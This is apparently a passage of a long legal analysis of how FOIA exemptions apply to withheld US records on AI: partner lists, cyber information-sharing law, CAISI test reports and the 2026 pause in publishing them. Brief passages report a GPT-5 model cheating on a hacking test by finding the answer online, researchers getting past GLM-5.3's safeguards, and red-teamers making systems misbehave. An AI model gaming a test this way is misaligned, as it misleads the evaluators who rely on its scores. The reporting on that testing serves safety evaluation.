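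Protect Democracy might not get the document even if it wins on procedure. In *Lesar v. Department of Justice* (1980), the D.C. Circuit held that some classification errors cast doubt on the whole decision while others are insignificant, so a mistake does not automatically lead to release. The order also permits classification after a request, so if the government loses on timing, it might have the right official classify the framework again. Protect Democracy would then have to return to arguing about whether releasing the text would be dangerous. Its most realistic favorable outcome is probably a redacted copy that omits the security arrangements but includes the rules for joining and for choosing partners.

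## Company information in government hands: the names of early-access partners

Most of the pages that the government withheld from Protect Democracy come from 28 messages to AI developers that list the "trusted partners" allowed to use a model before its public release. The messages total 46 pages and contain no rules. According to Bot Mutiny, 27 are emails and one is a letter from the Commerce Department. The government says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. It claims that the names are classified, and it also relies on Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, and on Exemption 3, through a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

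The earliest message is dated June 25, so officials began clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the rules for it. Some of the early messages may concern Mythos 5, one of the two models that Anthropic had to suspend in June. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, access to Mythos 5 was restored first to organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners, and the government never disclosed who those organisations were or how it chose them.

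### How courts decide what is confidential

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person. FOIA does not define "confidential". In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to get such information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

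The same court made an exception in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), whose facts closely resemble voluntary AI testing. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities set up an institute to study safety incidents at their plants. The institute voluntarily gave its reports to the commission, on the understanding that the commission would not share them without the institute's consent. The court ruled against an advocacy group that sought the reports. It kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies must supply, but held that information they volunteer is confidential if they would not customarily release it to the public.

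The advocacy group had warned that an agency and an industry could work together to get around FOIA by having companies volunteer information the agency could have demanded. The majority answered that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Four judges, in a dissent written by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have kept the older test.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much food-stamp money each participating shop took in. After a trial, the judge found that release might do the shops some competitive harm but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to disclose the figures. The department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade association did, and won. The Supreme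 Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. He feared that the majority's reading would keep information from the public for reasons no better than "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

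An agency that wants to use Exemption 4 today therefore has to work through six steps:

1. The information is a trade secret, or is commercial or financial.
2. It came from a person outside the federal government.
3. The supplier customarily and actually keeps it private.
4. The government assured the supplier, expressly or by implication, that it would stay private. The Supreme Court left open whether this is always necessary.
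5. The agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or another law prohibits disclosure.
6. The agency has released every part of the record that it can reasonably separate.

Courts disagree about the fifth step. The Supreme Court did not have to apply the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule in *Argus Leader* because the request was older than the rule. Later in 2019, a federal judge in California reasoned in *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* that Exemption 4 protects confidentiality itself. Disclosure always destroys confidentiality, so on this view the fifth step adds nothing to the third.

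The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, took the opposite view in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). The journalist Charles Seife wanted records about the approval of a drug for a form of muscular dystrophy. The court held that the exemption protects the supplier's commercial or financial interests, so the agency must show that disclosure would foreseeably harm those interests. The agency still won, because it and the manufacturer showed in detail how competitors could use the withheld material. *Seife* restores something close to the requirement Breyer wanted, but it does not bind the court in Washington that is hearing Protect Democracy's case.

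The government could also avoid *Seife* by invoking the 2016 rule's exception for disclosures that another law prohibits. The D.C. Circuit has held that the Trade Secrets Act reaches at least as far as Exemption 4, so the government can argue that the Act prohibits releasing anything the exemption covers. Under that reading, the 2016 rule would have almost no effect on Exemption 4, although Congress expressly excluded only Exemption 3 from the rule.

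### Whose information is a list of partners?

A customer list is an ordinary example of confidential commercial information, and many companies guard theirs. In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023), where the Bureau of Prisons had refused to name the suppliers of a drug used in executions, the D.C. Circuit held that a fact is not "commercial" merely because its disclosure would have commercial consequences. The government has a stronger claim here because the identity of a developer's customers is commercial in itself.

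The harder question is whether the partners' names came from the developers at all. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve made emergency loans to banks, and the news company Bloomberg asked who had borrowed and how much. The Fed refused, citing Exemption 4. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), the Second Circuit ordered disclosure because the Fed had not obtained this information from the banks. A bank could tell the Fed that it wanted a loan, but the information that the loan had been granted came from the Fed's own decision.

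By the same reasoning, a developer can tell ONCD that a hospital is its customer, but ONCD doesn't learn from the developer that the government has cleared the hospital for early access. Officials made that decision and told the developer, which is why the messages go from the government to the companies.

The government can reply that each name still reveals a customer. Courts protect an agency's own documents to the extent that they would reveal what a company supplied. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA* (2023), the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold its own comments on Boeing's 737 MAX submissions for this reason. But the Second Circuit ordered the release of the names of the Fed's borrowers, even though those names also revealed which banks had sought help.

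Whether Exemption 4 applies depends largely on how officials selected the partners. If ONCD simply approved the lists it received, the messages are nearly copies of the developers' own information, and the exemption fits well. If officials added organisations, struck some out or ranked them by their own criteria, the result looks more like a government decision. The president's order allows for some of each. *New AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), describes developers and the government collaborating to identify partners. The phrase "derived from" customer lists is compatible with both accounts, so a judge would need a sworn explanation of what ONCD did with the lists.

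If *Seife* applies, the government must also explain how a competitor could use the names. A rival might approach a customer it had not known about, or learn which industries a developer is winning. But the names alone do not reveal prices or contract terms, and little is left to protect if the developer or the customer has already announced the relationship. Some of the harm should also fade once the model is on general sale. Hackers might use the list to find organisations that hold an unreleased model. This may well be the most serious danger, but it belongs under Exemption 1 because it is a security harm and has little to do with the developer's position in the market.

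Even if every name is exempt, the messages, which average less than two pages, probably contain other information, such as the conditions of access and the office that gave the clearance. A count of partners by industry would show whether early access went mainly to hospitals and utilities or to large software companies, provided no category was small enough to identify its members. The government's position that it cannot separate any releasable information is hard to accept without evidence that even these details would identify a customer.

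### What the developers can do

If ONCD proposed to release the names after all, Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, would generally require it to notify the developers first and hear their objections. An agency that rejects an objection must also explain why in writing and tell the company the release date in advance, so that the company has time to sue.

The order gives these rights to the supplier of the information. A bank whose name appears on a developer's list did not supply the list, so it would probably have to rely on the developer to object.

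An agency need not notify the developers if it has already decided to withhold the names. The developers may therefore never have had to say whether they want the names kept secret, and so far the public has only the government's description of their wishes. The third step of the test concerns how a company customarily treats its customer list, so the government will probably need declarations from the developers themselves, and their answers could differ.

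The leading case on suits to block release is *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler sued to stop the Defense Department from disclosing reports on the make-up of the company's workforce. The Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not give a company the right to require it. The Court also held that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act. A company can, however, sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, and argue that a release would be unlawful.

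A developer that proves Exemption 4 applies can usually stop an agency from releasing the information, unless another law authorises the release, because the D.C. Circuit reads the Trade Secrets Act to cover at least what the exemption covers. A developer can also join a requester's lawsuit, as the grocers did in *Argus Leader*, and continue the case after the agency gives up.

### Is a partner's name a cyber threat indicator?

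The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share information about attacks with one another and with the government, mainly by protecting them from lawsuits for doing so. It also exempts from FOIA any "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" that a company shares with the federal government under the Act. Agencies must withhold both "without discretion". The Act almost certainly qualifies under FOIA's Exemption 3 because it names that exemption, as any secrecy statute passed since 2009 must.

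Courts may never have tested the 2015 Act, though. It is not in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), which lists only secrecy laws that courts have accepted and so omits any that no court has considered.

The dispute will probably be about what the Act covers. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" a listed item, such as a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, malicious probing of a network, the harm an incident caused, or any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A defensive measure is an action, device, technique or similar measure, applied to an information system, that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability.

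The name of a bank does not describe a vulnerability or a method of attack. The government might argue that a partner with early access is a likely target, and that its identity is therefore an attribute of a threat. But almost any organisation with a computer network is a likely target, so this reading would make nearly every company's name an indicator. The government could more plausibly argue that using the model to find and repair flaws is a defensive measure, but a name only identifies who is taking the measure and does not describe it.

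Other parts of the text also weaken the claim. Because the FOIA exemption applies to information shared *with* the government, and these messages went from the government to developers, the government has to rely on the customer lists behind them. The U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* includes the section that lets companies share indicators "for a cybersecurity purpose", that is, to protect an information system. The index gives the customer lists a broader purpose, national security.

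Congress has also shown that it can expressly protect customers' names. The Justice Department's list includes a provision of the Commodity Exchange Act that covers "names of customers", but the 2015 Act has no such phrase. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has a confidentiality clause for licence applications and related information that might suit the single Commerce letter better, but it is not among the grounds that Bot Mutiny reports.

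Winning this point could cause problems for the government. The 2015 Act generally forbids federal agencies to regulate anyone's lawful activities using indicators that companies have shared. If the customer lists were indicators, a company that lost early access could argue that officials had used protected information to decide what it could lawfully buy. The government would have to answer that the framework is not regulation, a question already at issue in its dispute over Exemption 5.

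The government also claims Exemption 3 for the seven-page framework. This claim looks even weaker because officials wrote the framework, and it presumably contains rules for reviewing models. Any passage that repeated a company's vulnerability report would be exempt, but the Act does not justify withholding the surrounding passages.

### GOLD EAGLE and the expiry of the 2015 Act

The Act fits GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, much better. When the White House announced the program on July 14, it had already begun collecting and ranking vulnerabilities from several industries. A developer that reports an unrepaired flaw to the government is sharing the kind of information the Act describes, so the report's protection from FOIA disclosure is mandatory. The case for secrecy is also strong, because an attacker could use the report at once.

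The terms on which companies join raise a separate question, because they are part of a contract rather than information about a vulnerability. Protect Democracy also points out in its complaint that the Act protects companies that share information but does not authorise the government to set up or run a clearinghouse.

The Act is temporary. It expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, and it then lapsed again for several days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). On February 3, 2026, the president signed a renewal retroactive to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That renewal ran to September 30, and a further extension moved the date to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber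 info-sharing law* (2026).

The Act was still in force on December 8, when House leaders introduced a spending bill that would extend it again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

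A lapse in the Act should not affect the 28 messages. A saving clause, reproduced in Lexaris' *6 USC 1510*, keeps the Act's provisions in effect for information obtained under it before it expired, and all of the messages date from when the Act was in force. Protection for the names therefore depends on whether they qualify under the Act, not on whether it is renewed. A lapse would affect what companies send afterwards, including new reports to GOLD EAGLE. A senior official said at the clearinghouse's launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

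### The agreements between CAISI and developers

CAISI's agreements to test models raise the same questions about company information and may provide a further ground for secrecy. A federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company, under which each contributes staff, equipment or other resources to a research project. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, the laboratory must not disclose confidential commercial information it obtains from its partner. It may also protect the results of the joint work from disclosure for up to five years, if they would have been confidential commercial information had the company supplied them.

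The second rule would make a large difference to AI testing. When government staff test a model, the developer has supplied the model but not the score, so the score may fail the second step of Exemption 4. The five-year rule treats the score as though the developer had supplied it. The rule also operates through Exemption 3, which is not subject to the foreseeable-harm rule, so a requester could not rely on *Seife*. The Justice Department's list includes the section, based on cases against the National Institutes of Health and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

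It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements are of this kind. In its 2024 announcement, NIST described its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding. At about that time, it used cooperative research agreements for the larger consortium of companies and universities it formed to work on AI safety, which suggests it saw a difference. But an agreement under which NIST provides testers and a developer provides a model for a specified research project could meet the statutory definition whatever its title. The 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI could also differ from the earlier pair.

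A requester would benefit from asking for the agreements first, because they should show which legal authority NIST used. The five-year rule should not cover the text of an agreement, because it is not itself a research result.

The five-year rule has limits even for a true cooperative research agreement. The laboratory may protect the results but does not have to, and the rule covers only the sort of results that a company keeps private. Developers often publish scores on dangerous abilities when they launch a model. A developer that does so will have difficulty arguing that the government's score on a similar test is confidential, though it could still make that argument about an unrepaired weakness or an unreleased model.

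NIST has no general power to withhold AI test results on the ground that releasing them would be dangerous. When it investigates building failures, however, its director can withhold information whose disclosure might jeopardise public safety. A court accepted that provision under Exemption 3 in 2011. Congress could pass a similar one for AI, which would let officials argue directly that disclosure is dangerous instead of relying on the law of business secrets.

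### Would companies stop sharing?

The usual argument for protecting company information is that the government would otherwise get less of it. In *Critical Mass*, the nuclear utilities argued that plant staff might be less frank about mistakes if they expected their reports to become public. Cooper and colleagues advise AI developers to insist on assurances that the law and technical safeguards will keep their information from spreading further before they hand over a model. They also note that companies can choose when and how to take part in the government's review. If developers withdrew, the government would learn about dangerous abilities later, perhaps at the same time as the public.

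Industry makes similar warnings about the 2015 Act. When it expired in 2025, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) wrote that losing its protections, including the FOIA exemption, might discourage sharing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that a coalition of 35 industry groups is now pressing for renewal. These are predictions by companies that benefit from the Act, and they do not show how much FOIA contributes to the problem. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims, which may worry their lawyers more than FOIA requests do.

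The argument is much stronger for vulnerability reports than for partners' names. A developer has to tell the government who its customers are to get them early access to a model, so it would have a reason to submit the list even if the names later became public. It also has reasons to stay on good terms with an administration that cut off two models in June. Cooper and colleagues add that a developer that refused testing could face criticism if its model later proved harmful. However, some customers, possibly including the hospitals and utilities that the program is supposed to help, might decline early access to avoid attracting hackers.

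Secrecy has its own drawback, because the early access that officials grant is valuable. A company that has it can repair its systems, or build products, before its competitors can. According to the complaint, outsiders cannot tell whether certain companies, or even countries, got access through undue influence or favouritism, and independent and open-source developers seem to have no way of applying. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of a history of using regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment.

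That is a plaintiff's accusation, and Protect Democracy has no direct evidence that officials chose these partners improperly. But the list is the most obvious place to look for such evidence. An outsider with the list could compare the partners with lists of political donors or government contractors and see whether direct competitors received the same treatment.

Publishing the names after a delay would meet many of the objections on both sides. The government could publish its selection criteria and the number of partners now, and the names some months after each model's general release, with exceptions for organisations that could show a particular danger. Developers would keep most of the commercial benefit of secrecy, and favouritism would be easier to detect, though too late to help a company that had already lost business. FOIA does not let a judge impose this compromise just because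 it seems sensible, but ONCD could adopt it for future models by telling developers, before they submit their lists, that it will eventually publish the names of the partners it clears. Those developers could then hardly claim that they had been promised privacy.

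## The evaluation reports that the US testing centre stopped publishing

The White House never published its framework or its list of partners, but CAISI used to publish some of its test reports by choice. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told the center to stop. It has published three evaluations since then, all of Chinese models.

### How many evaluations, and how many reports

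On May 5, 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. CAISI and its predecessor had published about five reports by then, and there are now about eight. Some press accounts have treated the larger figure as the number of published reports. For example, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) described a "public track record of more than forty evaluations".

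| Published | Model | Developer | What the report covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, US | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI, US | Biology, cyber, software |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | Ability, cost, security, censorship |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | Ability, censorship, adoption |
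| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | Ability, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Ability, security, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | Cyber |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Cyber |

The count is approximate because NIST's list of the center's updates is incomplete. In early December the list showed six evaluation notices and left out the one for Kimi K2 Thinking, which has its own page.

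The gap between tests and reports may be even wider than these figures suggest. NIST mentioned "more than 40 such evaluations" in a passage about its agreements with developers, and CAISI needs no agreement to test a Chinese model that anyone can download. If the figure covers only tests under agreements, the two reports from 2024 may be the only ones from those tests that the public has seen. But NIST has not explained what it counts as one evaluation. Some may have ended in a few slides or a phone call to the developer, so nobody outside the government can say how many unpublished reports exist.

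### What the published reports disclosed

The last report before the pause, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), gives scores for DeepSeek's model and three American models on nine sets of tasks. It lists the hardware, the settings and the limits on how much text each model could process in the longer tasks. CAISI chose its tests in advance so that it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

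CAISI combined the scores using a statistical method designed for school exams. In this method, a model *i* with ability θᵢ completes a task *j* of difficulty δⱼ with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where the function σ turns any number into a probability. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then put the abilities on a scale like the one for chess ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task were more than ten times as high.

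According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it about eight months behind, partly because of tests that DeepSeek had not reported. One of these, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite software in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks private, so no developer can train a model on them.

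CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which came out after the pause began, is 21 pages long and covers more dangerous capabilities. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do.

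The assessment also covers GLM-5.2's own safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. CAISI described the kinds of hacking request it used but did not publish their wording. It disclosed even less about its biology test, which it described in two sentences without giving the number of questions.

CAISI has sometimes gone further and published excerpts from transcripts. In a post on models that cheat in tests, NIST showed OpenAI's GPT-5 finding the answer to a hacking exercise in an online write-up. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for another OpenAI model, o3, across 40 exercises.

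These documents matter to a requester because they show how CAISI can separate safe material from hazardous material. It can publish the scores, the methods and the names of American competitors while withholding the questions. An official who claimed that a similar unpublished report had no separable parts would have to explain how that report differs from the published ones.

### The pause of June 2026

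The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's June 2 order on AI. *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's article, identifies one of those officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

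The Journal's sources also described a dispute over who should do the testing. Some officials thought the president's order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have been as much about who controlled the testing as about danger. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

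On June 26 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. In the letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) published, he supported a role for the intelligence agencies in testing but asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

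CAISI started publishing again a few weeks later, without announcing that the pause was over. It released the *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026) on July 17. Six days later, it published a joint report with the British institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Its report on GLM-5.3 followed on September 17, according to Anthropic's study of that model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The center has also continued to issue guidance on methods.

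The Associated Press nevertheless reported on November 8, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the center "has stopped publishing its research" and that in August Congress had begun to ask why the reports had stopped. NIST's pages show that the claim about publishing is wrong as a general statement. It is right about American models, but CAISI had not published a separate evaluation of one since December 2024, so the June instruction cannot explain most of that gap.

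American models still appear in the reports as comparisons, though less clearly than before. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives Mythos Preview's scores by name. The Kimi K3 report says that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company, without naming them. One report is too little to establish a change of policy, but leaving out the names would be an easy way to keep publishing about China while saying less about American companies.

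### A report that NIST finished and never released

An earlier case suggests that reports can go unpublished for reasons unrelated to security. In October 2024, NIST supported a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where outside researchers attacked several AI systems to find their weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. Wired reported in August 2025 that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as spreading misinformation or leaking personal data. They had also found gaps in NIST's guidance on AI risks. NIST wrote a report on the exercise around the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it.

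Wired's sources, several of them anonymous, said NIST had held back some AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One participant thought politics must have been involved. Another linked the decision to a move away from subjects the new administration associated with diversity programs. None of this proves why NIST shelved the report, and the participants had an interest in seeing their work published. But nobody in Wired's account gave security as the reason, and many of the targets were commercial products or open models that anybody could test.

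If someone requested the red-teaming report, NIST could not legally refuse because the report was politically awkward. It could more plausibly argue that the report was a draft that nobody approved, and that argument would also apply to CAISI's unpublished reports.

### What a requester would face

There seems to be no public record of a request for an unpublished CAISI evaluation. Law Street Media's *FOIA Requesters Probe Trump Administration AI Moves* counted well over 100 requests about AI in the logs that federal agencies published in roughly the first eight months of 2025. The requests it described concerned subjects such as a chatbot at the Food and Drug Administration and drones at the border. The count came before the pause and covered only agencies with monthly logs, so an unreported request may exist. Protect Democracy's lawsuit does not ask for evaluation reports either.

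A requester could sensibly begin with CAISI's work on Mythos Preview. CAISI has published nine of that model's scores, so it could hardly refuse to confirm or deny that it tested the model (a Glomar response). The requester could ask for any final report, the full table of results and any summary that CAISI sent to Anthropic. NIST would probably first cite Exemption 5 to withhold them.

#### Is it a draft?

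NIST could argue that a report is not final until the director approves it for publication. But under the Supreme Court's *Sierra Club* decision, the test is whether the agency treats the document as its settled view. If CAISI sent a report to a developer or another agency as its findings, it has probably treated the report as final, even if the public never saw it.

CAISI's publishing practices make the line harder to draw. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but includes a share-market figure from July 17, the day it was released, so someone was still editing it that day. CAISI published the Kimi K3 report as "preliminary" a week after the model came out, then updated it in August. An agency that chooses to publish preliminary results can still withhold other drafts, but it will find it harder to show that releasing them would do concrete harm.

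A finished report can also be exempt if it only advises another body that makes the decision. In *Renegotiation Board v. Grumman Aircraft* (1975), regional boards had written reports on whether defence contractors had made excessive profits, and a national board then made its own decision. The Supreme Court let the government withhold the reports because the regional boards had no power to decide. CAISI has no power to stop a model's release, so NIST could argue that CAISI's reports are similar.

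The comparison works only if a government decision followed. When CAISI tested a model and told the developer about a weakness, the company made the main decision, and Exemption 5 does not protect a company's deliberations. Sending the report to the developer would also raise the problem from *Klamath*, because the developer has its own interests to protect. The government should have a stronger claim to the exemption for tests since June 2026 that officials used to decide how to treat a model under the framework.

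#### Are scores facts or advice?

An agency must normally release facts that it can separate from advice, even in a document full of advice. A count of the tasks a model completed looks like a fact, while a recommendation that the developer delay the model's release is advice. The rating of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro falls between the two, because it depends on which tests CAISI included and how it weighted them.

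Two appeals courts disagreed about a similar problem in 1992, when the Commerce Department was again the defendant. The 1990 census had missed several million people. Statisticians calculated corrected figures, but the Commerce Secretary decided not to use them. California's legislature asked for the corrected figures for its state, and the Ninth Circuit ordered their release because the figures would reveal little about how officials had reached the decision. Florida's House of Representatives made much the same request and lost. The Eleventh Circuit thought the figures were in effect a recommendation, since they came from disputed choices of method that the Secretary had rejected.

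Neither ruling binds the courts in Washington. California's case is probably the better guide for AI scores, because CAISI has already published its statistical method and releasing the scores would reveal little more about its private deliberations. Under the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning, NIST might be able to withhold the combined rating but still have to release the raw scores. The requester would lose little, since anyone could roughly estimate the rating from the raw scores and the published method.

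#### Is anything in it classified?

CAISI's own evaluations are meant to be unclassified, but its 2026 agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, and staff from other agencies can take part. Some reports are therefore likely to contain classified passages. The executive order on classification also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that they do not reveal separately. A list of the best American models and the kinds of attack each one could complete might qualify.

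Older reports are harder to withhold as classified. The president's June order did not by itself classify what CAISI had written earlier, so officials would have to review each report. For the Mythos Preview report, they would also have to explain why it was secret when its main cyber scores were on NIST's website. The details of successful attacks could still be properly classified.

#### Does it contain company secrets?

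Exemption 4 should matter little for reports on open Chinese models, which CAISI usually runs on servers it rents. It should matter more for reports on American models, because their developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, and what the testers learn could reveal how an unreleased product works.

Much would then depend on whether the agreement was a cooperative research agreement, which could keep the results secret for five years. NIST's list of updates uses that term for an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, but not for the agreements with large developers. This is weak evidence that the developer agreements are of another kind, so a requester would still need to see their text.

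For any model already on sale, the exemptions together probably leave a requester with the scores, a description of the tests and some of the findings. NIST could properly remove the private questions, working attack code and unrepaired weaknesses. For an unreleased model, the requester might get very little until launch day.

### Must NIST post the reports without being asked?

FOIA's posting duty, in § 552(a)(2), is of limited use here. Its most promising category covers records that an agency has already released to one person and that others have requested or are likely to request, so a first request must succeed before the duty applies. Once released, a report on a famous model would almost certainly qualify, and NIST should post it even if no one else had requested it yet.

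It is uncertain whether a court could enforce that duty for the public as a whole. In *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that FOIA lets a judge order an agency to give records to the plaintiff but does not let the judge order the agency to publish them.

The Ninth Circuit took a broader view in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Department of Agriculture* (2019). The department had for years posted its inspection reports on zoos, laboratories and animal breeders, then removed them from its website in early 2017. The court held that judges can order an agency to post records that FOIA requires it to post. Congress soon ordered the department to restore the inspection reports. Like CAISI, the department had stopped a useful voluntary practice, but people had repeatedly requested the inspection reports, so the plaintiffs could rely on FOIA's requirement that agencies post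 frequently requested records.

The June instruction may fit § 552(a)(2) better. If Cairncross or anyone else put it in writing, and NIST adopted it as the rule for what the center may publish, it could count as a statement of policy. The government might answer that it was only a temporary order to staff. A requester could ask for the document anyway, along with any later message that allowed the July reports. These records would show whether the pause covered all models or only American ones, and whether the pause is still in force. If the officials gave the instruction by telephone, there may be no document to release.

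### Was the pause justified?

An attacker could use CAISI's reports to help choose a model. The GLM-5.2 assessment identifies the open model that was probably the best at cyberattacks when it came out, and adds that the model will help develop them unless the request is openly malicious. Foreign developers can also see where they trail and which abilities to work on. When the president ordered a new classified system for measuring cyber abilities, it was reasonable to pause publication for a few weeks to check that CAISI's next report would not reveal anything that system was meant to protect.

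These concerns do not match what CAISI published next. It continued to report on open Chinese models, which criminals can run on their own computers and whose safeguards they can remove. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for a competitor of the model's developer, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyberattacks. If naming a capable model is dangerous, naming this one was more dangerous than publishing a score for an American model that only approved customers can use.

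Officials could reply that defenders need a warning about a model that is already publicly available, while a warning about a restricted model can wait. That is a fair reason to publish at different times, but it doesn't explain why separate reports on American models have not appeared since those models went on general sale.

The lack of published reports most affects people who cannot run such tests themselves. A hospital that buys an AI system has the developer's figures, and CAISI's work on DeepSeek shows how flattering those can be. Researchers lose results from private tests that developers have not trained their models on. Evaluators outside government can provide some of this information, but few of them get models with the safeguards switched off. Congress is better placed to get the reports, because FOIA's exemptions do not authorise agencies to withhold information from it. A committee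 can demand the reports, but a single senator who writes a letter, as Budd did, can only ask for them.

Publishing only about foreign models also makes the remaining reports less believable. When the center released its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the evaluation found an OpenAI model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for the same results. The 2026 evaluation fit his claim less well, because it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI still published that result, which is good evidence that its staff were reporting what they found. Readers have no similar evidence about its unpublished findings on American companies.

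## Tests run by the National Security Agency or by private auditors

If NIST refused to release a CAISI report, a requester could sue, and NIST would have to defend each deletion. The outcome could be very different if another body had written the same report.

| Who holds the only copy | Does FOIA apply? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes | Partial release |
| National Security Agency | Yes, but a 1959 law protects information about its activities | Refusal, perhaps without confirming that the report exists |
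| Office of the National Cyber Director | Yes | Depends on the exemptions |
| National Security Council | No | Nothing until years after the president leaves office |
| A private auditor | No | Whatever the auditor and the developer publish |

### Classified benchmarking

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responsible for the classified process that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold for covered models.

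The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, after consultation with the National Cyber Director and others. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes this to mean that the director decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives nobody outside the government a right to see them.

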